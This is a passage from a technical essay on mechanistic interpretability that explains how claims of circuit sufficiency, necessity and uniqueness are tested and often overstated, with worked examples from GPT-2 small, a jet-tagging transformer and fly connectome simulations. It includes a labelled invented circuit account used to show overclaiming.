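| "the circuit can perform the task as well as the whole model" | Sufficiency | With all other heads knocked out, the mean logit difference stays within 13% of the model's 3.56. |
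| "the circuit contains all the nodes used to perform the task" | Completeness | For every K, knocking out K leaves the circuit and the model with similar scores. |
| "the circuit doesn't contain nodes irrelevant to the task" | Conditional minimality | For each head there is some K such that, once K is out, removing the head changes the score by at least 1% of 3.56. |

Each rewriting changes the claim. "As well as" becomes "within 13%", which is closer to the introduction's other statement that the circuit "completes the bulk of this task". "All the nodes" can only mean all the attention heads, because the model cannot do the task without its MLP layers and the circuit does not list them. "Used" doesn't match the formula either, which also requires backup heads that the intact model barely uses. "Irrelevant" suggests a stricter test than the formula, since a head passes if it makes a 1% difference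 after some other heads are removed.

Wang and colleagues themselves found that the claim in the middle row is false in some cases. They write in the introduction that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", so copying out the three explanations as findings would misreport the paper.

The abstract and the three explanations contain no claim of necessity, either for single heads or for the whole set. There is also no clear claim of uniqueness, since the paper's title refers only to "a circuit".

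### An invented account

Language models now write circuit accounts too. The system that Haklay and colleagues studied takes 20 prompts and a list of components, groups the components, and describes what each group does. The following account, including its numbers and heads, is made up, but its style is typical. The task is to choose "are" over "is" after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet".

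> The model relies on a compact circuit of four attention heads to make the verb agree with its subject. Head 5.2 detects whether the subject is plural and passes this to heads 7.1 and 7.4. These heads carry it to the end of the phrase, where head 9.3 promotes the matching verb. Ablating head 9.3 reduces accuracy from 94% to 61%, confirming that this is the mechanism responsible for agreement. The circuit uses no information about the second noun.

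"Relies on" claims necessity, but it could mean that each head is necessary or that the four together are. "Compact" means only that four is a small number, which is a weaker claim than minimality. In the second sentence, "detects", "carry" and "promotes" describe roles, while "passes this to" also makes a claim about which heads read from which.

The only experiment is in the third sentence. If accuracy means choosing correctly between two verbs, guessing would score 50%. The intact model scores 44 points above guessing and the model without head 9.3 scores 11 points above, so the knockout removes three quarters of the advantage. This is good evidence that head 9.3 is individually necessary, provided the replacement value was suitable. "Confirming that this is the mechanism" then extends the result to all four heads and to the untested properties of sufficiency, completeness and uniqueness.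 Nobody ran the four heads alone, looked for other heads or knocked out the remaining three.

The last sentence is a negative claim about content. It means that changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" would leave the heads' outputs, or at least their effect on the verb, unchanged. This would be easy to check, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone did.

Rewritten as explicit claims, the account looks like this:

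- **Individual necessity:** On [which sentences?], with [which value?] in place of head 9.3's output and everything else running normally, accuracy falls from 94% to 61%. The account reports this result.
- **Joint necessity:** With all four heads knocked out, accuracy falls to about 50%. Untested.
- **Sufficiency:** With every other head knocked out, accuracy stays within [what margin?] of 94%. Untested.
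- **Completeness:** For every selection K of the four heads, circuit and model score alike without K. Untested.
- **Uniqueness:** No other set of heads passes the same tests. Untested.
- **Roles:** Each head does what the second sentence describes, and passes its result to the heads named. Untested.
- **Content:** Changing the number of the second noun does not change what the four heads contribute. Untested.

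The roles assigned in accounts like this deserve particular suspicion, because the prose may read smoothly even when a test of a role has failed. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, and that most failures came later, when the agent had to test a proposal. Some test plans were incomplete and some code did not run. Only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded for GPT-5.4, one of the models.

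### A checklist for minimal-circuit claims

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating part of this work. The proposed tool uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains clear evidence for each item on a checklist, and marks the item as failed if the evidence is missing or unclear. The items include sufficiency, necessity, small size, results on held-out data, causal interventions, and comparison with a baseline where no effect should appear.

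A toy account of an indirect-object circuit passed eight of the tool's items and failed two. The account did not report whether the circuit stayed the same under different random seeds or explore ties in greedy pruning. Greedy pruning removes components one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal does the least harm. A tie occurs when removing either of two components would do equal harm.

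Ties between components affect whether the pruned circuit is unique more than how small it is. In the toy model with two routes, every component is equally dispensable at the start. Pruning that begins with a ends at {c, d}, and pruning that begins with c ends at {a, b}. Both circuits are as small as possible, and a researcher who ran the procedure once would see no sign of the other one.

The checklist has no item for completeness or for roles. An account of the set {a, b, c} could pass on sufficiency and joint necessity even if the model has a second route that needs d. An account with all its labels swapped could pass every item. The tool checks only what an explanation contains, so it cannot detect an experiment that someone ran badly or did not run. Lan and colleagues do not claim the list is exhaustive, and they warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of rigor.

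### Literal and charitable readings

Joshi and colleagues examined how much it matters whether readers hold authors to their exact words. They used a language model to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, comparing the strength of evidence each method can provide with the strength the wording implies. On a literal reading, the wording was stronger than the evidence for 53.5% of the claims. When they allowed for conventional phrases such as "the circuit", the figure was 47.0%. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so a shortage of space does not explain it.

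These percentages are rough. Seven language models given the same instructions agreed unanimously on the strength of the wording for only 34.4% of the claims. When the researchers repeated the classification with the same model but a simpler procedure, the rate fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. The instructions also treat "may encode" as "encodes" and ignore qualifications elsewhere in the paper. They put "encodes" at the highest of three levels, but the researchers' checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers could misunderstand a paper, not what its authors believed or whether the findings are correct.

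Strict reading has its own risks. In *Position*, another paper about causal claims, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should list the assumptions behind any such claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. This is good advice, and following it would fill in most of the template. But Lin and Liu criticize Wang and colleagues for not stating that their circuit accounts for all causal pathways. Wang and colleagues had made this a criterion, tested it and reported that the circuit fell short. Lin and Liu also give the number of heads as 10 instead of 26. Their larger audit found no section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but it relied on titles, abstracts and publication details, where no such section would appear. Their smaller audit is better evidence because it examined the main text of ten papers. It also found no dedicated section,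 although six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part.

The charitable reading is right for reporting what researchers think, but someone who plans to edit or certify a model needs the literal reading, because they have to know what would follow if the words were true. Under either reading, the experiments limit what can be concluded. The grammar often shows which reading fits. If a paper introduces "a circuit" and later refers to "the circuit", the word "the" only points back to the set already described. "The mechanism" is harder to read charitably when a sentence presents it as the result of an experiment, as the invented account does with "confirming" after a test of one head out of four.

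## Testing whether the circuit is enough on its own

Nobody in the invented account of verb agreement ran the four heads by themselves. Doing so would take four steps:

1. Fix the inputs, the score, the replacement value and the largest acceptable gap.
2. Run the whole model on those inputs and record F(M).
3. Run it again with everything outside the circuit knocked out, and record F(C).
4. Compare the two scores.

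The inputs should be new, because a circuit chosen for its score on one set of sentences will tend to do better on that set than on others. In step 3, the circuit's components recompute their outputs from whatever now reaches them. If a component normally depends on a head outside the circuit, it receives an average in place of that head's output, and F(C) reflects any harm this does.

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small scores 3.56 and that their circuit of 26 heads scores 0.46 less. The circuit therefore scores 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's score. At 3.10, "Mary" is still about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times in the whole model.

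The 87% may be slightly too high. An appendix to the same paper gives the circuit's score before any further knockouts as 2.62, which is 74% of the model's score. Wang and colleagues do not comment on the difference. It seems safest to say that the circuit keeps between 74% and 87% of the model's score.

### What was still running

The test knocked out only attention heads. The MLP layers, the embeddings (the initial encodings of tokens and positions) and the layer norms (which rescale the residual stream before it enters a component) all kept running.

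The model cannot do the task without its MLP layers. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the score fell to −1.1, which makes "John" about three times as probable as "Mary". Knocking out only the first MLP layer also reversed the sign of the score. The sufficiency result therefore shows that these heads, together with all the MLP layers, embeddings and layer norms, are enough to keep most of the score.

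This narrower claim is still informative, because the model cannot choose between the names unless information about them reaches the last word, and only attention heads can move it there. The test shows that 26 heads can carry enough of that information.

A circuit made of edges can also appear to do a task almost perfectly because the test kept edges that aren't part of the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two tests. The strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected, while the loose test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. The loose test inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so the paper recommends the strict one.

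### Averages, full networks and empty circuits

A good average can hide bad failures on single inputs. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. It tests sufficiency in simulated fruit-fly nervous systems that use connectomes, which are maps of the connections between an animal's nerve cells. One simulation produces a walking rhythm with 4,604 neurons, and other researchers had already reported that 148 of these were enough to produce it.

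Mahdavi and colleagues ran the 148 neurons under 32 new random settings of the simulation. The rhythm score fell by 0.017 on average, within their tolerance of 0.05, and every run still counted as walking. But in the worst run the score fell by 0.332, more than six times the tolerance. Adding one more neuron reduced the largest drop to 0.004. Even 32 successes in 32 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

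The indirect-object circuit has a similar weakness. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in which the circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. Reporting the worst case, or the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model agree, would reveal such failures.

Passing the test is also meaningless if the circuit leaves nothing out. The whole network is always sufficient, because its gap from itself is zero, and an automated search can return the whole network as its answer. When Mahdavi and colleagues applied one of their search methods to a fly's entire central nervous system, the only circuit that passed at the strictest tolerance was the intact network, which they report as a failure of the method. A sufficiency score therefore means little without the circuit's size, which should include whatever the experimenter left running.

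The opposite problem is a task so easy that an almost empty circuit can do it. Any test has to keep the parts where information enters and the parts where the experimenter reads the answer, or there would be no task left to measure. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore measured what those parts could do with everything else removed:

| Simulation | All neurons | Input and output neurons | Result with only those |
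|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve cord | 2,488 | 72 | 94.9% of the normal response |
| Entire central nervous system | 176,422 | 18,752 | 25.4% of the normal response; every run fails |
| Walking | 4,604 | 145 | All 32 runs fail |

In the nerve cord, the search removed all 2,416 neurons other than the input and output neurons and lost only 5.1% of the response. The input and output neurons could already do nearly everything, so there was no circuit to find. Without that baseline, the result would look like a discovery about how little of the nerve cord the task requires. In the walking simulation, the input and output neurons failed completely on their own and adding three more made every run succeed, so those three clearly contributed. The entire nervous system is an intermediate case. Adding 93 neurons turned failure into a pass, but only at a tolerance that allowed half the response to be lost.

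These results describe simulations, not flies. In an earlier version of the nerve-cord simulation, which had no inhibitory neurons, the input and output neurons alone produced 36.9% of the response.

For a neural network, the corresponding baseline is F(∅), the score with every candidate component knocked out. A fair measure of sufficiency counts from there:

share recovered = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

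A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model and 0 if it only matches the empty circuit. The score can go above 1 if the circuit outperforms the model, or below 0 if it does worse than the empty circuit.

The indirect-object result needs no correction, because its baseline should be about 0. When every head is replaced by its average for the template, nothing at the last position depends on which names are in the sentence, so the model gives each name the same logit whether it is the right answer or the wrong one. Since the names are random, the differences between the right and wrong names' logits cancel out over many sentences.

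### A worked curve from particle physics

Other scores do not start at zero. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, by whether they were produced by top quarks or by lighter quarks and gluons. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random jet of the other kind. Guessing gives 0.5, and the full model reaches 0.9793.

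The model has 16 heads in its main layers. Rai and Ganguly chose six, set the outputs of all the others to zero, and added the six one at a time, measuring AUC on 50,000 jets at each step. In the table, L0H1 means head 1 of layer 0. The last column gives the result of the formula above with 0.5 as the baseline.

| Head added | AUC | Share of full AUC, as reported | Share of the improvement over guessing |
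|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 0.8676 | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| L3H3 | 0.8921 | 91.1% | 81.8% |
| L1H0 | 0.9054 | 92.5% | 84.6% |
| L0H2 | 0.9089 | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| L1H3 | 0.9469 | 96.7% | 93.2% |
| L1H1 | 0.9527 | 97.3% | 94.5% |

The reported percentages overstate how well the heads do, because random guessing would already score 51% of the full model's AUC. The first head reaches nearly nine tenths of that AUC but recovers about three quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. The six heads together still do well, although 8 of 200 random sets of six heads did at least as well.

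Even an AUC of 0.5 may be too low a baseline. Rai and Ganguly trained a simple classifier on the particles' initial encodings, before any attention head had acted on them, and it reached an AUC of 0.918, higher than the model achieves with the first four heads of the circuit. The comparison is imperfect, because the classifier learned to use those encodings directly and the model's later layers did not. But it shows that much of the task can be done without attention heads. A run with all 16 heads switched off would show how much the rest of the model can do.

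The shape of the curve depends on the order in which the heads are added. The biggest jump after the first step comes from adding L1H3. Rai and Ganguly explain this by saying that L1H3 works only once the heads added before it are in place. That may be right, but they tried only one order. L1H3 was the second most important head when they knocked out heads one by one, so it might also have produced a large jump if added second.

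They say that they did not test minimality. The curve shows that six heads are enough to reach an AUC of 0.9527, but it doesn't show whether all six are needed. The last head adds only 0.0058 to the AUC.

Pooling all the jets also hides some weakness. When Rai and Ganguly split a sample of 10,000 jets into three groups by mass, the circuit kept between 90.6% and 92.4% of the full model's AUC in each group, compared with 97.3% overall. If random guessing counts as zero, the range for the three groups is only 80% to 83%. AUC compares pairs of jets, and the pooled figure includes many pairs that differ widely in mass and are probably easier to tell apart.

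### How far a result reaches beyond its inputs

A circuit may pass on one set of sentences and fail on others that seem to pose the same problem. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this with seven variants of the indirect-object task. Some varied the number of people, some the grammar (active or passive, for example), and some the content, such as single letters in place of names. For each variant they used 600 prompts to find a circuit automatically, keeping the 5% of edges that seemed most important. They then ran each circuit on 200 new prompts from another variant and compared it with the circuit found for that variant. They did this for seven pairs of variants in each of three models:

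| Model | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 4 |

When three other tasks are included, both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 comparisons. Some of the failures may be mild, because any shortfall larger than sampling noise counted as a failure, but others were severe. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what a particular box contains. The circuit Qwen2.5-7B used for questions about the first object on the list recovered 93% of the model's score on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

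Even a circuit found on a wider range of prompts may combine separate parts for different tasks, and its sufficiency score won't show this. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with addition problems and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered 92% of the score on addition and 70% on boxes, at least as good as the circuits they found for each task separately. Yet the addition circuit scored −17% on boxes, and the box circuit scored 12% on addition. The mixed circuit was sufficient for both tasks because it contained the parts for each, with 98% of its edges also appearing in one or both of the separate circuits.

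A circuit's output can differ from its model's after even a tiny change to the input. Hadad and colleagues, working with small image classifiers, required the circuit's output to stay within a fixed tolerance of the model's on every possible image within a small distance of the originals. Sampling cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many such images. So they joined a copy of the circuit to the full model, gave both the same input, and used software that can prove limits on a network's output to bound the difference between their outputs.

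They found circuits by removing components one at a time for as long as the circuit still passed. One version of the procedure checked sampled images, and the other required a proof at each step. They repeated both 100 times on each of four image collections:

| Images | Sampled circuits that hold throughout | Proved circuits that hold throughout | Average size, sampled and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
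| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 and 6.8 |

The method guarantees the 100%, so the informative results are the low percentages and the circuit sizes. On the digit images, about four in five of the ordinary circuits disagreed with the model on some input very close to an image on which they had passed the test. Adding roughly three neurons was enough to prevent this.

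Hadad and colleagues then did the same for the replacement value, allowing any value that the knocked-out parts could take across a whole region of inputs. Of the circuits found by using averages, 55.7% of those for digits and 33.3% of those for photographs stayed within the tolerance.

A circuit fails these tests if it goes wrong at even one point, which may be an image or a combination of values that would never come up in practice, so the low percentages do not mean that the circuits usually go wrong. Proofs are also slow. A digit circuit took about ten minutes with a proof, instead of a third of a second without one, and the method cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. For a language model, the practical substitute is to test on deliberately varied prompts, which gives no guarantee about the prompts left out.

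### Why "a sufficient circuit" is not "the circuit"

Even if a circuit passes on every input, other circuits in the same network may pass too. Researchers can count them if the network is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly.

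They also counted the ways of explaining each circuit. An explanation assigned every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. Several gates often fit the same neuron, depending on the cutoff between activations counted as 0 and those counted as 1. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 explanations each.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, even though Méloux and colleagues left out the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

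Raw counts like these exaggerate the disagreement. The two-route toy model has 14 sufficient sets because any set containing {a, b} or {c, d} is sufficient, but 12 of them only add unnecessary components to one of those pairs. Many of the 85 XOR circuits may likewise be smaller circuits with unnecessary components added. Choosing the smallest circuit would exclude these larger versions, but Méloux and colleagues found that selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

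The number of different circuits that pass the test also depends on the tolerance. In the walking simulation, Mahdavi and colleagues found only one set of 148 neurons that passed at a tolerance of 0.05, which was the published set. At 0.10, at least three different sets of 148 or 149 neurons passed.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that works, even if there are competing explanations.

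*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* accepts that a task can have many sufficient circuits but questions whether they are competing explanations. The experiment used a copying task in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model is given five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. Four versions of the task each used words from a different frequency band, from fairly rare to very common, and a fifth used a natural mixture. Three searches for each version in each model gave 75 circuits.

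The circuits looked different, and those for rarer words were larger, but the searches had apparently added different extra edges to the same core. The differences therefore don't show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Edges that the search had found for only one band also improved performance on the others.

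Such a result would mean little if the tests could not recognize separate mechanisms, so the researchers tried them on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer. Knockouts confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The tests could still have missed effects in the copying task smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, and they could not detect differences inside a single component.

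This finding is compatible with the failed transfers in the indirect-object task. Rai and colleagues changed the structure or content of the prompts, while the copying experiment changed only how common the words were. In both cases, the researchers learned more by running each circuit on the other's inputs than by comparing lists of edges.

However, good transfer does not prove that two circuits share a mechanism. In the toy model, {a, b} and {c, d} would each succeed on every input that the other handles, but they have no component in common. In the copying task, the evidence for a single mechanism was the shared core. A good way to look for such a core is to repeat the search and keep the edges that appear in most runs, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests. If those edges cannot do the task alone, the model may have more than one route to the answer.

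## Testing whether the components are needed

A test of necessity leaves the routes outside the circuit running, whereas a test of sufficiency switches them off. Those routes can make up for the loss of a route inside the circuit and hide how much it contributed. The result also depends on what "necessary" means, and research on circuits uses the word in three senses.

### Three senses of "necessary"

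| Sense | Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual necessity | The model fails without this one component | Knock out the component and leave everything else running |
| Joint necessity | The model fails without the whole set | Knock out the whole set at once and leave everything else running |
| Membership in every sufficient circuit | No circuit can do the task without this component | Search for a sufficient circuit that leaves the component out |

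Testing whether a component is individually necessary takes one altered run of the model per input sentence, as does testing whether a set of components is jointly necessary. Testing whether a component belongs to every sufficient circuit requires a search. Finding one sufficient circuit that lacks the component refutes the claim, but proving it requires showing that no such circuit exists.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how hard searches like this are. It formally defines a necessary circuit as a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, but its summary table describes it as the neurons that are part of all circuits for a behavior, which is a much stronger condition. In the toy model with two routes, {a, c} meets the formal definition because every sufficient circuit contains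 a or c. But no component belongs to every sufficient circuit, since {a, b} and {c, d} are both sufficient and share no components.

The two versions are closely related to joint and individual necessity. If a set overlaps with every sufficient circuit, what remains after removing it cannot be sufficient, so the set is jointly necessary. Likewise, a component that belongs to every sufficient circuit is individually necessary. The reverse can fail when components interfere with each other, as they do in Niels and Iván's example and in GPT-2 small.

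Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small necessary circuit is NP-hard, so nobody knows a general method that stays fast as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem stays hard even for shallow networks with few inputs and outputs, as does the search for a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on a single input. These are worst-case results for simple networks without attention, and both searches might be easier in a particular trained network.

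They also identify a more manageable question, which is whether knocking out any selection, up to some size, from a given set of components changes the output. If the set is small, a researcher can try every selection, since three heads have only eight subsets and ten have 1,024.

### Noising and denoising

Many experiments replace a component's output with its output on another prompt instead of an average. The researcher chooses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. There are then two ways to proceed:

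- **Noising:** run the corrupted prompt and save the component's activation. Then run the clean prompt with the saved activation in place of the normal one, and see whether the behavior breaks.
- **Denoising:** run the clean prompt and save the activation. Then run the corrupted prompt with the saved activation in place, and see whether the behavior returns.

Noising tests which components the model needs to keep the behavior, while denoising tests which are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and an example with logic gates shows why. Suppose components A and B each output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and component C combines their outputs through either an AND gate or an OR gate to produce the answer.

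If a researcher noises A, B is still 1, so the AND gate's output falls to 0 but the OR gate's stays at 1. If the researcher denoises A instead, B is still 0, so the AND gate's output stays at 0 but the OR gate's rises to 1. The table gives C's output before and after each patch.

| Patched | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 → 0 (found) | 0 → 0 (missed) | 1 → 1 (missed) | 0 → 1 (found) |
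| B alone | 1 → 0 (found) | 0 → 0 (missed) | 1 → 1 (missed) | 0 → 1 (found) |
| C alone | 1 → 0 (found) | 0 → 1 (found) | 1 → 0 (found) | 0 → 1 (found) |
| A and B together | 1 → 0 (found) | 0 → 1 (found) | 1 → 0 (found) | 0 → 1 (found) |

Noising one component at a time finds every part of the AND gate but misses both inputs of the OR gate. Denoising one at a time does the opposite. Patching A and B together has an effect on both gates with either method.

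Noising and denoising are easy to mix up. Heimersheim and Nanda twice write "denoising" in their explanation of the OR gate where the argument requires "noising". One review of the field describes the tests correctly in its main text but swaps them in a figure caption, which links corrupted activations in a clean run with sufficiency and clean activations in a corrupted run with necessity. Anyone who followed the caption would report necessary components as sufficient ones. It is safer to write out which activations went into which run.

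"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning in denoising than in a test that runs the circuit alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the model needs the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's saved activation reflects the earlier computation. But the neuron could not do the task if every other component were turned off, because it would receive no information about the prompt's words.

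The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. Denoising the head restores the answer if the corrupted prompt changes only "Nobel", but does nothing if both positions hold random words, because the neuron still lacks "Peace".

### The name movers and their backups

In GPT-2 small, the name movers and the backup heads behave somewhat like the inputs of an OR gate. Wang and colleagues found the three name movers by their large effects in path patching, which held all other heads at their normal values. To check for other heads that do the same job, they then knocked out all three at once and let the rest of the model respond. The score fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4.

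Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers removed and found that several other heads now had a large effect on the output. From these they chose the eight backups by the 2% threshold. Four of the backups resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to Mary and the first mention of John and copy both names. Another favors John, and the last, 9.7, attends to the second mention of John. They say that the exact choice of backups has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

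The negative name movers changed as well as the backups. They suppressed the right answer less strongly, and one of them, 10.7, began to promote it. The model's compensation therefore came from both added support for "Mary" and reduced opposition to it.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Knocking out the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 in the intact model to 2.29, a loss of 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Knocking out the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

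To test whether the rise in the backups' output helps preserve the answer, Gong and colleagues knocked out the name movers again while holding the backups at their normal values. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7, which indicates that the backups' response does help. But eight heads that they selected by their own method, without using the published labels, accounted for a loss of 0.90 in the same test, so the eight published backups are not the only heads involved.

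In the intact model, the backup heads contribute 0.57, more than a fifth of the total logit difference. That is a lot for heads that supposedly do little until the name movers fail, so "backup" describes how they respond to damage better than it describes their normal state.

### Self-repair in other models

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. It is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on the "Hydra effect", named after the monster that grew new heads, which found that later parts of a model made up for about 0.7 of a lost contribution. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simple formula for the relation:

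change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + (self-repair).

If a head directly adds 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the model makes up 0.7 of that when the head is knocked out, the logit difference falls by only 0.3. The knockout shows that the head matters but understates its contribution by 70%. The amount of repair can also change with training. Fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task increased self-repair for head 9.9.

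*Every Ablation Is a Dose* recounts that Rushing and Nanda traced some self-repair to layer norm and some to a small number of neurons. Layer norm can produce repair without any component taking over, because removing one contribution changes the scale of the residual stream, which can enlarge the remaining ones. Gong and colleagues tested whether this explained their result by holding the scaling fixed. The backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance, so rescaling was not the main cause.

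*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) follows the process in more detail by removing ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small language model. As more heads are removed, the backup response grows and the heads that suppress copying weaken until they have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues saw the same two changes. The paper also finds repair in OPT and Llama models, but it does not show which model repairs itself best, because the experiments did not remove equal contributions from each.

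*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gives more weight to opposition between heads and attributes the backup effect to a coupling already active in the intact model. The seven heads that fit its account on the indirect-object task are all counterweights, meaning that they push against the name movers. On this view, some of the apparent replacement after a knockout is a weakening of that opposition. The evidence for recruited backups is still good, because holding them at their normal values makes the model worse, but a small drop after a knockout is not enough to distinguish recruitment from weakened opposition.

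Nobody has settled why models develop this redundancy. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause but did not test this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it would favor models that still work with parts missing.

### What a harmless knockout shows

If knocking out one head leaves the average score unchanged, the rest of the model can reach that score without the head, at least on these inputs and with this replacement value. The head may still have contributed to the score when it was intact. For example, GPT-2 small can do without any one of its later MLP layers, but not all of them at once.

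Gong and colleagues prove that greater precision alone cannot solve the problem. They construct a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, the same local effect on the output and the same knockout effect of zero. The two differ only after something else has been removed, so no score based only on such measurements of single components in the intact model can distinguish them, however many prompts the researcher uses.

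Their method therefore measures each component twice, once with the main components present and once with them knocked out, and ranks components by how much their importance grows. They measure importance by the change in the model's whole output distribution, but the idea is easy to write with the score F. If S is the set already removed, the growth for component v is

[F(M \ S) − F(M \ (S ∪ {v}))] − [F(M) − F(M \ {v})].

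In the toy model, let S be {a}. Knocking out c has no effect in the intact model, but it lowers the score from 1 to 0 once a is removed, so the growth for c is 1. The same is true of d, so removing a reveals the second route, which runs through c and d. The growth for b and e is 0, because b has no effect without a, and e never has any effect.

On the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads in this way. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, with similar damage to the model, the figure dropped to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

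The method works less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads, the growth score agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to know which components to remove first. If knocking out a head with no known partners does no harm, the researcher should at least measure the head's direct effect with the other heads held at their normal values, and knock it out together with heads that do similar things.

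### Necessary without being specific

Conversely, a harmful knockout is not always evidence of a mechanism for the task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the first MLP layer, the logit difference changed sign, so the model favored "John". By the test of individual necessity, this layer matters more than any name mover, but it seems unlikely that its function is specific to identifying indirect objects.

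A more likely explanation is that the first MLP layer helps to prepare tokens for the layers that follow. Wang and colleagues' method also suggests this. When they simulated what the name movers would write, they took each name's representation from the residual stream after the first MLP layer, so they treated that layer's output as part of how the model encodes a name. A component with this job would be necessary for many different tasks.

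The change of sign is another reason for caution. If a knockout only erased the information about which name is correct, the score should move toward 0. A score well below 0 means the damaged model consistently assigns a higher probability to the wrong name. The other components are then responding to an unusual input, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of what the missing layer contributed.

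Researchers need to test specificity separately, by repeating the knockout on text unrelated to the task. Gong and colleagues did this using KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move, with 0 meaning no change. Knocking out the name movers and the published backups gave 0.09. When the knockout set included eight random heads instead of the backups, the value was 0.24. When it included the heads that the new method ranked just below its top eight, the value was 0.86. Knocking out a set like this last one can lower the task score simply because it disrupts the model in general.

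A good result on this test shows only that the components matter less on the unrelated text chosen, which may not include other tasks that depend on them. General damage to the model counts against the claim that the set is *the mechanism for* the task, but not against the claim that it is necessary for the task.

### Does necessity require counterfactual evidence?

Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary knockout experiments cannot establish necessity at all. They rely on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs:

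1. **Association:** does A vary with B?
2. **Intervention:** does changing A change B, on average?
3. **Counterfactual:** in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been different?

Evidence from one rung does not answer questions on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place knockouts on the second rung, because researchers usually report an average over many prompts. They place necessity on the third. To say that a set S was necessary for the output on a prompt x₀ is to say that

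output on x₀ with S knocked out ≠ output on x₀ with S intact.

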